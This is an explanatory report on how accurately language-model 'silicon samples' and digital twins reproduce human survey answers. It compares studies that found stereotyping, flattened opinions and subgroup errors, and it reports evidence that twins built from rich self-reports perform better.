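For its second report, Verasight let GPT-5 reason step by step and added data on voter turnout and some information about attitudes. These changes did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. One estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 percentage points.

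To test whether politics is unusually hard to simulate, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers in December 2025 to submit questions, which it put to 2,000 American adults. A language model then predicted each person's answers from their demographic traits. Morris and Leff (2026) conclude in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that the simulated answers failed to match human patterns on both political and non-political questions, and that accuracy depended on the type of question as well as the topic.

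This design is fairly good because outsiders wrote the questions and the human answers were almost certainly too recent to appear in the model's training text. Verasight sells surveys of real people, which gives it a commercial interest in the result. But *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* shows the human and simulated shares side by side, so anyone can check the comparison.

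Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (30 September 2026). They tested whether synthetic surveys could duplicate the results of high-quality polls, using digital twins, which give a model more information than a short list of demographic traits. The synthetic surveys still estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

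According to one chapter of the Pew report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the simulated answers exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. In May, Pew Research Center had listed much the same faults in a summary of earlier studies: simulations stereotyped groups, were worse at reproducing Republican views than Democratic ones, and showed too little disagreement.

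Researchers often change the prompt, the questions and the model together, so it is hard to tell from these reports how much a better model helps. Chen and colleagues changed only the model. They gave identical personas to two models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and to two from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each persona listed the age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party of someone who answered the General Social Survey between 2016 and 2024. Each model answered ten questions on subjects such as trust, gender roles and confidence in institutions. The topline errors below are Jensen–Shannon divergences, so 0 is a perfect match.

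| Model | Individual answers correct | Topline error, single answers | Topline error, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 0.082 | 0.017 |

With single answers, the smallest model was the worst at predicting individuals but the best at predicting the topline. This is probably because the stronger models chose the typical answer for each persona more consistently, which made them right about more individuals but left too few simulated people with unusual opinions. The smallest model also had the lowest topline error for single answers on the World Values Survey, where Chen and colleagues used 16 questions and people from 63 countries.

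Asking Haiku for probabilities instead of single answers improved its topline results far more than switching between any of the models in the table. The smallest model could not always follow this instruction, and 85% of the probabilities it gave on the World Values Survey were unusable.

### What an error of 0.4 standard deviations means

A single score for topline accuracy can sound better than it is. The "moderately faithful" averages that Lam and colleagues obtained for Singapore were off by 0.40 standard deviations when GPT-5.4 answered one block of questions at a time, and by 0.37 when it answered the whole questionnaire at once. Differences of that size are small to medium by the usual conventions in psychology, but large for a poll. If opinions follow a bell curve, shifting everyone by 0.4 standard deviations turns an even split into 66% against 34%.

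For estimating an average, the 60,360 simulated questionnaires were about as accurate as interviews with four or five randomly chosen Singaporeans. The average of n randomly chosen people typically misses the true average by about 0.8/√n standard deviations, so an error of 0.4 corresponds to n = 4 and an error of 0.37 to a little under 5.

The errors were also very uneven. Lam and colleagues used eight questions on the effects of immigration, scored 0 for disagree, 1 for hard to say and 2 for agree, and 19 on whether various kinds of behaviour are justifiable, scored from 1 (never) to 10 (always). These are some of the averages:

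| Question | Real Singaporeans | GPT-5.4, block by block | GPT-5.4, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration fills important job vacancies (0–2) | 1.24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Immigration gives asylum to political refugees (0–2) | 0.52 | 1.76 | 1.30 |
| Divorce is justifiable (1–10) | 4.14 | 6.02 | 6.24 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (1–10) | 3.38 | 5.05 | 4.20 |
| Euthanasia is justifiable (1–10) | 4.06 | 4.34 | 4.10 |
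| Theft is justifiable (1–10) | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Political violence is justifiable (1–10) | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the immigration questions, subtracting 1 from the average gives the share who agree minus the share who disagree. Real Singaporeans who disagreed that immigration gives asylum to refugees outnumbered those who agreed by 48 percentage points. In the silicon samples, those who agreed led by 76 or 30 points, depending on the method. The model predicted the opposite of the majority view, perhaps because it drew on general arguments about immigration instead of what people in Singapore think about their own country.

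An average of 2.00 on job vacancies means that practically every simulated Singaporean agreed, whatever their age, job or class. For seven of the 19 kinds of behaviour, practically everyone answered "never justifiable" under both methods. These are clear examples of the near-universal opinions that Pew found. But the simulated Singaporeans were noticeably more tolerant of divorce and homosexuality than the real ones, so the model's answers were not consistently too strict or too lenient.

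Combining the two methods would not have helped much, because they missed in the same direction on 24 of the 27 questions. Both had larger average errors on the immigration questions (0.60 and 0.47 standard deviations) than on the justifiability questions (0.31 and 0.33). A question about an AI law is probably more like one about immigration than one about whether theft is justifiable, because it concerns jobs and a disputed policy and has no near-consensus answer that the model could default to.

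### How totals can match while the structure fails

Toplines do sometimes match very well. Haiku's error of 0.011 on the General Social Survey is close to perfect. To see whether the answers behind such a match also fit together properly, Chen and colleagues measured how far a person's group predicts their answer, using a statistic called eta-squared:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

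The measure is 0 if the groups answer alike and 1 if a person's group predicts their answer exactly. Chen and colleagues subtracted the human value from the model's to get a stereotyping index, which is positive when group membership predicts the model's answers better than it predicts people's.

The index was positive for all four models on both surveys, and more accurate toplines did not reliably lower it, so a researcher who checked only toplines could miss the stereotyping. When Haiku switched from single answers to stated probabilities on the General Social Survey, its topline error fell by nearly 90%, but its median stereotyping index rose slightly, from 0.048 to 0.059. Sonnet's topline error also fell, from 0.082 to 0.017, while its index rose from 0.081 to 0.104.

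On some questions, the models greatly exaggerated the link between political views and other opinions. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but between 60% and 69% in the models' answers. Real liberals and conservatives barely differ in their confidence in banks, and political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation, compared with up to 67% in a model's answers.

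Eta-squared can rise because the groups' averages move apart or because people within each group become too alike. Chen and colleagues found that the models typically widened the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. If every gap between political groups on the banks question became four times as wide, the variation between groups would grow 16-fold, because it depends on the square of the gaps. Politics would then explain about 20% of the variation in answers. To reach 67%, the variation within each group would also have to shrink by almost nine tenths. Too little variation within groups is therefore probably a large part of the explanation, even though Chen and colleagues describe their result as the opposite of flattening. They use "flattening" to mean that groups look too similar to one another.

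An index of 0.05 may mean little by itself, because eta-squared tends to come out too high in small samples and Chen and colleagues drew only about 100 personas per question. With 100 people in seven groups, a trait unrelated to the answer would still appear to explain about 6% of the variation on average. But this bias cannot account for a difference between 1.5% and 67%. It also doesn't explain why Sonnet's index for single answers was three times as high as the smallest model's, since both played the same personas.

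These errors matter because surveys are often used to find the group with the strongest opinion. A company launching an AI product might want to know which customers most need reassurance. Chen and colleagues found that the models identified the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. That may do little harm where the groups hardly differ. More worryingly, the models sometimes showed a gap of at least 25 points between groups where the real gap was at most 10. On the World Values Survey, this happened in up to 41% of cases.

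Relationships between one opinion and another can go wrong in the same way. Imagine a survey of 1,000 people, of whom 500 worry that AI will take jobs and 500 support a new AI law. A silicon sample reproduces both totals exactly:

| Opinions held together (invented figures) | Real people | Silicon sample |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about jobs, supports the law | 280 | 450 |
| Worried about jobs, opposes the law | 220 | 50 |
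| Not worried, supports the law | 220 | 50 |
| Not worried, opposes the law | 280 | 450 |

Among the real people, 56% of those worried about jobs support the law, compared with 44% of the others. In the silicon sample, the figures are 90% and 10%. The correlation between the two opinions is 0.12 among the real people and 0.80 in the silicon sample. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate support for the law if everyone came to worry about jobs, and assumes that the newly worried would think like those who already are. The forecaster would predict a rise from 50% to 90% using the silicon sample, but only to 56% using the human data.

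Barrie and Cerina tested 28 language models and found that simulated belief systems tend to be too tightly ordered in this way. This may be because people often hold combinations of opinions that a political commentator would find odd, and a model that writes a typical progressive or conservative will leave most of those combinations out.

Lam and colleagues could not measure many of the relationships between opinions because they had to drop every question to which all the simulated people gave the same answer. This left 78 of the 171 possible pairs among the 19 questions on behaviour.

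A silicon sample can also produce the right level of support but assign the opinions to the wrong people. If 60% of real people support a law, a model could match that figure exactly by giving 60% of its personas a "yes" at random. On average, personas would then agree with their human counterparts 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so a 52% match is no evidence that the model can predict who supports the law. Any real difference between young and old, or between nurses and programmers, would disappear from the results.

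Chen and colleagues guarded against this mistake with a lookup table of common answers, and they added statistical methods that also learn from real respondents. The best of these methods on the General Social Survey was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each answer from a person's traits. It predicted correctly for 62.2% of people, compared with 58.9% for the best language model.

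On the World Values Survey, the models trailed the table by 14 to 22 percentage points in exact matches. That measure makes the failure look somewhat worse than it is, because many of the scales are long and a near miss counts the same as a large one. Measured by distance, the models' answers were off by at least 1.83 points on average and the table's by 1.74, so the best models were only about 5% worse. Still, they did not beat the table, which is about as simple as a prediction method can be.

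### Whether rough accuracy is enough

Defenders of silicon samples can accept most of this evidence, because their best argument is that exploratory work doesn't need the accuracy of a published poll. A company with 40 ideas for an AI product cannot survey the public about all of them, so it has to choose a few by some cheaper method, often the opinion of whoever is at the meeting.

Silicon samples cost much less than human surveys. A survey provider may charge tens of thousands of dollars to give 1,000 people a ten-minute questionnaire, according to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article carried by the radio station AM 920 The Answer. Simulating 1,000 people with the cheaper of the two Singapore methods would cost about $5. That is less than one human interview costs, and the results are about as accurate as those from four or five human interviews. This may be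 a good deal for someone who would otherwise have no data.

The Singapore results also give some support to the idea that a model can rank things better than it can measure them. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.4's ranking of 19 kinds of behaviour by acceptability had a rank correlation of about 0.92 with the human ranking when it answered the whole questionnaire at once. For the eight statements about immigration, the correlation was about 0.73. The behaviour ranking is partly obvious, since people predictably condemn theft more than divorce. The immigration ranking is a more interesting test, and a correlation of 0.73 is high enough to help with a shortlist. However, the statement about asylum ranked last among real people and fourth in the simulation, so a shortlist can still contain a bad mistake.

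Defenders also point out that cheap human surveys have serious problems of their own. CMOtech Asia, a trade news site, describes a study in which a survey's conclusions could change depending on where an online panel found its recruits. An AI-generated audience gave results close to those of the human samples. The researchers propose using synthetic audiences for exploratory work before larger human studies. Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology, called the study "some of the first solid, large-scale evidence" that such an audience can stand in for a human panel.

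Fraud is another problem for cheap human surveys. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI bot accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece, could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. Pew recruits its own panel members at random and they take fewer than two surveys a month, so a cheat could earn about $22. A silicon sample looks better if the realistic alternative is an open online panel full of bots rather than a Pew poll. But the possibility of fraud also weakens the good result that CMOtech Asia reports, because if online panels are unreliable, resembling them is not strong evidence of resembling the public.

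A similar objection applies to the comparison with simple statistical methods. Chen and colleagues' table of common answers works only because thousands of people have already answered the same question. Nobody has such a table for a product that does not exist yet, so a company could not use one in place of a language model, which can answer questions about the product immediately. Still, the table outperformed the models in a fairly easy case, on well-known surveys that have been public for years, and it would be surprising if the models did better on an unfamiliar subject.

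Verasight's most careful attempt at a synthetic poll, described in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, had errors of about 2 points on questions that pollsters ask often, but as large as 12.8 points on less common questions, which exploratory research mostly uses.

Even so, critics and defenders do not disagree much about this use. Verasight advises against replacing human surveys with synthetic data when making decisions, but it accepts the data as "exploratory signals". They disagree mainly about what happens next. If a company uses a silicon sample to choose five ideas out of 40 and then surveys real people about those five, it will find any that the simulation overrated but miss any good ideas that the simulation rejected, because it never asks people about them. Including a few randomly chosen rejected ideas in the human survey would be a fairly cheap way to find out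 how often this happens.

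## Errors by demographic group and country

A company launching an AI assistant may care less about the national average than about whether older customers, or Brazilians, will accept it. Silicon samples can get a group wrong in three ways. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people rate the assistant from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good):

| Invented ratings | Younger people's average | Older people's average | Older people who give a 1 |
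|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.4 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Flattening | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Stereotyping | 3.8 | 2.6 | 20 |
| Shift of the older group's average | 3.4 | 3.8 | 2 |

Flattening leaves both averages correct but removes the unusual answers, so the company would not learn about the ten older people who hate the product. Stereotyping widens the gap between the groups from 0.4 to 1.2 but leaves the overall average at 3.2. In the last row, the older group's average has moved up, so the company would conclude that older people like the assistant more than younger people do. If it had moved down instead, the gap would have widened and the result would have looked like stereotyping. Telling these errors apart therefore requires a human average for each group, not just the gap between them.

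### Why models get groups wrong

Language models learn mostly from text on the internet, which some people write much more of than others. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) notes that 37% of the world's population has never been online. If a model's training data includes little text by members of a group, its answers for them may drift towards the views of people who write more. *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation* (Qu and Wang, 2024) found some support for this when GPT-3.5 simulated American respondents to the World Values Survey. The model matched men, university graduates and the upper and middle classes better than other people. However, it also matched older people better than younger ones, which fits this explanation less well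 because older people don't write most of the text online.

Who writes about a group also matters. Online authors seldom mention their own race or disability, and text that refers to "a blind person" often comes from someone else. A model that plays a blind person may therefore imitate what sighted people imagine a blind person would say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson call this misportrayal, and their 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is the main test of it.

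Researchers recruited 3,200 participants in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated members of a group they did not belong to. In the summer of 2023, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models gave 100 free-text answers per identity to each question. The researchers used six measures of similarity to check whether each model's answers were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations, for a total of 24 comparisons per question across the four models.

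Asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America today, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, they were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for Generation Z and people with impaired vision, 26 for women and 15 for White people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4's persona with impaired vision mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border, which probably few people with impaired vision would bring up first.

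These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because six measures of the same answers are not independent tests. They also don't measure how many points a poll would be off. But a follow-up experiment supports the explanation. When the prompt used a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", the answers usually moved closer to what Black participants wrote about themselves. Names often appear next to text their owners wrote, whereas labels mostly appear in text about the people they describe.

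All four models also flattened the groups. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the way models learn, which rewards them for predicting likely text. This explanation seems incomplete. Training minimises the cross-entropy,

−Σ q log p,

where q is how often each continuation really occurs and p is the probability that the model gives it. Suppose 60% of a group writes "yes" and 40% writes "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 99% has a loss of 1.85. The training objective therefore penalises overconfidence, and a model that learned perfectly would preserve the minority view.

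More of the flattening probably comes from later steps. A researcher may ask for only the most likely answer, which removes minority answers. Developers also train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which can favour agreeable answers over blunt or eccentric ones. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suspect that this training made the two GPT models especially flat. It can't be the only cause, because one of the small models was trained on data without moralising answers and still gave flatter answers than people did. Making GPT-4's word choice more random didn't fix the problem, because its answers turned into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as human ones.

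A profile also leaves out most of what makes people differ. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women with identical profiles, one of whom consumes 800 kilocalories and the other 2,200. A model could vary its answers in the right proportions, but it could not use the profiles to match each answer to the right woman.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that replacing people with models would do some harm even if the models became accurate. Sighted people have often spoken for blind people, and researchers have blindfolded sighted volunteers instead of asking blind people. An accurate simulation would continue that practice, because a company using it would still decide without talking to anyone affected. The objection is strongest for questions about what it is like to belong to a group, where an answer's authority comes from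 personal experience. It is weaker when the simulation is a pilot for a study with real people, a use that Wang and her colleagues accept more readily.

They also found that demographic personas are unnecessary for some early product work. For collecting a wide range of reactions to, say, chatbots in therapy, random personas with hobbies and pets mostly worked at least as well as personas based on race or gender.

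### How large the errors are among Americans

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reports that in Verasight's first test, GPT-4o mini's estimates of Donald Trump's approval in June 2025 were off by an average of 8 percentage points for racial and age groups, twice the error for the whole sample. The model estimated that 85% of Black respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% in the actual poll. For young people, it estimated 76%, compared with 68% in the poll. It underestimated disapproval among people in the "other race" category, at 40% compared with 60%. Its estimate for Hispanic respondents was off by 4 points.

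Morris warns that a subgroup figure could be wrong by 30 points. Some of the largest gaps may be partly due to sampling error in the poll, since a sample of 1,500 contains few people from small groups. But it would normally include nearly 200 Black adults, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance does not easily explain a gap of 15. The simulated and real group figures had a high correlation, 0.93, but that is little help to a client who wants to know what share of Black adults disapprove.

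Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested many more models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Their paper is an unfinished draft, and the number of models is 18 in the abstract but about 30 in the tables. Every model in the tables has a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-5 mini's median error was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 33 for Republicans and 20 for Democrats.

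The draft also uses all of each respondent's answers to place them on a single left–right scale. Of the 27 models, 26 overstated the distance between the parties. The median small model overstated it by 120% and the median cloud-based model by 262%, so the error persists in more capable models.

Some companies promote silicon samples as a way to reach people whom pollsters struggle to find. Shor and colleagues tested this only with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old:

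| Group | Real respondents | Average error, in points | Issues on which the simulated majority was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10 | 80% |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 18 | 90% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 30 | 80% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 21 | 90% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27 | 50% |

The paper concludes that performance deteriorates substantially for uncommon groups, but the table supports this only in part. The average error for Black Republicans was slightly smaller than for Republicans in general, but the simulation predicted their majority view correctly on only half of the issues, no better than a coin toss. The survey's margin of error for this group of 121 people is about 9 points, so on closely divided issues the survey may have had the wrong majority too. The error for all respondents together was only 10 points because the larger errors for each party partly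 cancelled out.

### When only the order of the traits changes

The order in which a persona prompt lists traits can change the simulated answers, though it should not. Shor and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo play the same 200 people 100 times, shuffling the order of their demographic and ideological details each time. Support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 percentage points between the lowest and highest runs, depending on the question. The difference was at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions, and support ranged from 21% to 41% on one abortion question.

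These are the extremes of 100 runs, and some variation would have occurred even with a fixed order. The standard deviations were between 1.3 and 4.0 points, so a researcher who chose one order in advance would usually land within a few points of the average. But a researcher who tried several orders and kept the most convenient result could shift a poll by ten points without changing any facts about the respondents. Shuffling the traits separately for each persona should, at no extra cost, average out much of this error.

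### Other countries

Qu and Wang compared GPT-3.5's results across six countries on whether protecting the environment should come before economic growth. Its kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, was low even for the United States (0.239), and was 0.024 for Japan and 0.006 for South Africa.

The scores correlated at 0.97 with whether a country is Western, but with six countries this mainly means that the United States and Sweden did better than the other four. Prompt language does not explain the pattern well, since South Africa came last with English prompts and Sweden did better with Swedish ones.

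Qu and Wang also found that the direction of the error depended on the topic. Among Americans, simulated votes were 16 points too favourable to the Democrats, while simulated support for putting the environment first was 6 points too low.

Results from Chile look much more favourable. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) simulated 1,482 people whom a respected Chilean survey had interviewed face to face in 2024. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each matched the answers of 94% of respondents on trust in political parties.

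However, the three models have identical scores on every measure, and a program would get the same scores by giving everybody the majority answer. If 94% of people share an answer and the program gives it to all of them, its accuracy is 0.94 and its precision, weighted by how common each answer is, is 0.94² = 0.88. The study reports 0.940 and 0.883. So the study's best result probably comes from models giving everyone the same answer, which causes little error when nearly everyone agrees. On a question about how good or bad the country's economic situation was, 13 models were right for 44% to 55% of people.

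González-Bustamante and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between men and women or between urban and rural residents, and only slightly higher accuracy for people aged 45 to 59. This is evidence for the method, but a model that gives everyone the same answer will also be about equally accurate for each group on questions where the groups mostly agree. The researchers did not test for differences by education or class.

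The Korean evidence is the most directly relevant to AI. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, asked roughly 8,000 personas per model whether they used generative AI and seven other digital services, then compared the answers with a national survey. Gemini 3.5 Flash was off by 17.0 points on average, and EXAONE, a model LG developed in Korea, by 13.8. A locally developed model may therefore help a little, though EXAONE was worse than Gemini on three of the eight services. Both models ranked the services by popularity fairly well, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.91.

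Gemini and EXAONE made quite different errors by age. Gemini's estimates of digital service use were skewed too far toward the young. With each additional decade of age, its estimate of generative AI use fell by about 11 points relative to the real figure, and it underestimated video streaming among people in their sixties by 64 points. EXAONE tended to answer "yes" too often, and it overestimated social network use among women aged 70 and over by 42 points. A company could have concluded that older Koreans used digital services far less or far more than they really did, depending on which model it used.

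Both models also overestimated how many Koreans used generative AI in 2024, by 26 and 23 percentage points. The real share was 13.7% that year and 31.6% a year later, and the same simulated answers were only 7 and 5 points above the later figure. This closer match doesn't necessarily show that the models can forecast, because information from after 2024 could have leaked in. Kim and Cho ran the models in 2026, with personas that another model had written that year, and they say their design can't separate leakage from other explanations.

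The researchers also show that a word in the question can cause an error. The survey described short videos with a term that Koreans associate with subscription streaming. When the researchers named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead, the share of users in Gemini's simulation rose from 32% to 77%. They did not check whether this change also reduced the error by age, so some of the apparent stereotyping of older people on this item may come from the question's wording.

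### Why some tests exaggerate group differences and others shrink them

Chen and colleagues, Shor and colleagues, and Pew all found that simulated differences between groups were too large. In other tests, the differences were too small. Verasight's later digital twins made every party look more evenly split than it was, and Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) found in *Necessary for What?* that simulated differences were typically about a fifth of their real size.

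Wang, Shan and Ku had 11 open models predict respondents' answers in two American surveys from 15 demographic traits and each person's answers to eight other questions. In one survey, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White ones to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the 11 models predicted a gap of no more than 5 points. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say this.

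Part of the conflict comes from how researchers turn a model's output into an answer. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another support an AI law, and a model gives each member of the first group a 60% chance of supporting it and each member of the second a 40% chance. Averaging the probabilities, as Wang, Shan and Ku did, gives a gap of 20 points, half the real one. Taking each person's most likely answer instead gives 100% against 0%, which exaggerates the gap. Morris asked the model for the answer "most likely given the question and persona", which makes such exaggeration more likely.

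Simulations that are equally accurate about individuals can also err in opposite directions about a group. Suppose 90% of a party's members approve of the president. A simulation that gives every member the party's usual answer is wrong about 10 people in 100 and reports 100% approval, which stereotypes the party. A simulation that gets 10 people in 100 wrong at random flips, on average, nine supporters and one opponent, and reports 82%, which moves the party towards an even split. Random errors like these could explain Verasight's result, though that is a guess.

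Chen and colleagues' stereotyping index can rise even when a model shrinks the gap between groups, because it also rises when people within each group become more alike. In the invented example above, age explains under 3% of the variation in the real ratings if the standard deviation within each group is 1.2. If a model halved the gap between age groups but cut that standard deviation to 0.2, age would explain 20%, and the index would show strong stereotyping.

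Researchers also compare different pairs of groups. Wang, Shan and Ku counted only pairs that really differed by at least 5 points, while some of Chen and colleagues' most striking examples involve groups that hardly differ. A model that always produced a 10-point gap would exaggerate a real gap of 2 points and shrink a real gap of 30. The choice of pairs can't explain all of the shrinkage, because a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers recovered 74% of the typical difference in one survey and 55% in the other on the same pairs.

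These points don't fully resolve the conflict. Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps directly and found them two to four times too wide, and their index stayed high when models stated probabilities. But they had models write out percentages, while Wang, Shan and Ku calculated how likely each open model was to produce each answer. A model may write very different percentages for liberals and conservatives even when changing the label barely changes its probabilities of producing each answer. Running both methods on the same questions would show whether this explains the remaining conflict.

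Errors probably also depend on the demographic trait and the subject of the question. Shor and colleagues found that models rely heavily on party, even where it should matter less. In Wang, Shan and Ku's tests, simulated differences by income were about 71% of their real size, while differences by ethnic origin almost vanished. The typical model reproduced 76% of real differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in attitudes.

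Simulations usually predict the direction of a difference between groups more reliably than its size. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents agreed with one another too much but correctly predicted the direction of group differences on three of the four traits tested. Wang, Shan and Ku found that simulations got the direction wrong for about one in nine of the clear differences. The error rate was about a quarter for religion in one of their two surveys and almost half for ethnic origin in the other.

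### Whose reactions to an AI release a simulation would misjudge

None of these studies scored simulated reactions to an AI release group by group, so the following is inference.

Simulations would probably be most misleading about age differences. A model that associates technology with youth would predict that young people welcome a new AI assistant and older people resist it. But in Pew's June 2026 poll, concern about AI was more common among Americans under 30 than among those aged 50 to 64.

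A simulation with single answers would also tend to produce a false dispute between Republicans and Democrats over the release, although the parties' overall levels of concern about AI have converged. It would probably be less accurate about Republicans, and it might give Black Americans a standard liberal opinion. For religious and ethnic minorities, it would be more likely to miss or reverse a real difference than to produce a false one. Simulating blind people's reactions to an assistant that describes images would be especially risky, because the model may reproduce what sighted people expect them to say.

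Predictions about practical matters, such as who can afford a subscription, should be better, because affordability depends strongly on income and models predict differences by income fairly well. They are less likely to predict correctly which groups would trust the product. Outside the United States, a simulation might rank several AI services correctly, but its estimate of the share of people who would use each one could easily be off by 15 or 20 percentage points.

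In every group, simulations are most likely to leave out people without an opinion. Morris asked about limiting local zoning rules to allow more housing, which doesn't divide people clearly by party. Among real Americans, 28% were in favour, 43% were against and 29% didn't know, while in the simulation 59% were in favour, 41% were against and nobody was unsure. Many people would probably also be unsure about an AI product in its first week, and a company relying on a simulation that left them out would not realise how many people it could still persuade.

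## Digital twins built from real people's answers

A digital twin is a language model prompted with hundreds of one real person's survey answers, or with the transcript of a long interview with them. This gives the model more information than a list of demographic traits, which may leave out too much about the person. Researchers can then ask the twin and the person the same new questions and compare their answers.

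In one large study, adding people's own answers roughly halved most of the errors of demographic personas, but in another large study it hardly helped. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers scored the twins and how closely the new questions resembled the information the model already had about each person.

### How researchers build and score a twin

Building a twin takes little engineering. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) paid 2,058 American adults up to $37 each to answer more than 500 questions in four waves, which took about two and a half hours in total. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, and a set of classic psychology experiments. To make each twin, the researchers put all of one person's answers into the prompt as plain text and asked the model, which was the same for everyone,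 to answer further questions as that person.

Scoring is harder because people are inconsistent. Suppose someone answers 100 survey questions, then repeats only 80 of those answers two weeks later. If the twin matches 68 of the original answers, its raw accuracy is 68%, and its relative accuracy is 68 / 80 = 85%. Dividing by 80 is reasonable because it would be unfair to penalize a twin for missing an answer that the person would not give twice.

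However, relative accuracy can make a twin sound better than it is. Suppose a program that has no information about the person gives the most common answer to every question and matches 60 of the 100. Its relative accuracy is 75%, only ten points below the twin's 85%. In raw matches, the twin gains 8 of the 20 points between the program's score and the person's own consistency, or 40%.

The retest isn't a true ceiling either. Someone who answers "yes" at random four times out of five will give the same answer both times only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A program that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, so its relative accuracy is 118% (80/68).

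### The case for twins

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the optimistic case for digital twins in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking for their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

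*AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the twins in the first version of the study matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as people matched their own when asked again. The institute hoped that such twins might eventually show how people would react to product launches, but its *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* warned that they were not yet reliable.

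The first version used GPT-4o. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model. They scored 150 questions after dropping 27 that overlapped with the interview. The last column below divides each result by the participants' own consistency.

| Source of the predicted answer | Answers matched | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
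| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given both | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The demographic personas were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. The twins with both kinds of information closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic personas' accuracy and how consistently people repeated their own answers. Giving everyone the same answer could not achieve this, so the twins' answers must reflect something about individuals.

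Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of the interview material was redundant, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

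The extra information also reduced several of the errors that make demographic personas misleading about whole populations:

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the mean answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
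| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

These improvements are large, and they reduce flattening and stereotyping as well as errors in the averages. But the remaining errors still matter. If opinions follow a bell curve, an error of 0.16 standard deviations would make an even split look like 56% against 44%. Experimental effects five times too large would badly mislead anyone trying to learn how much a new policy would change people's minds.

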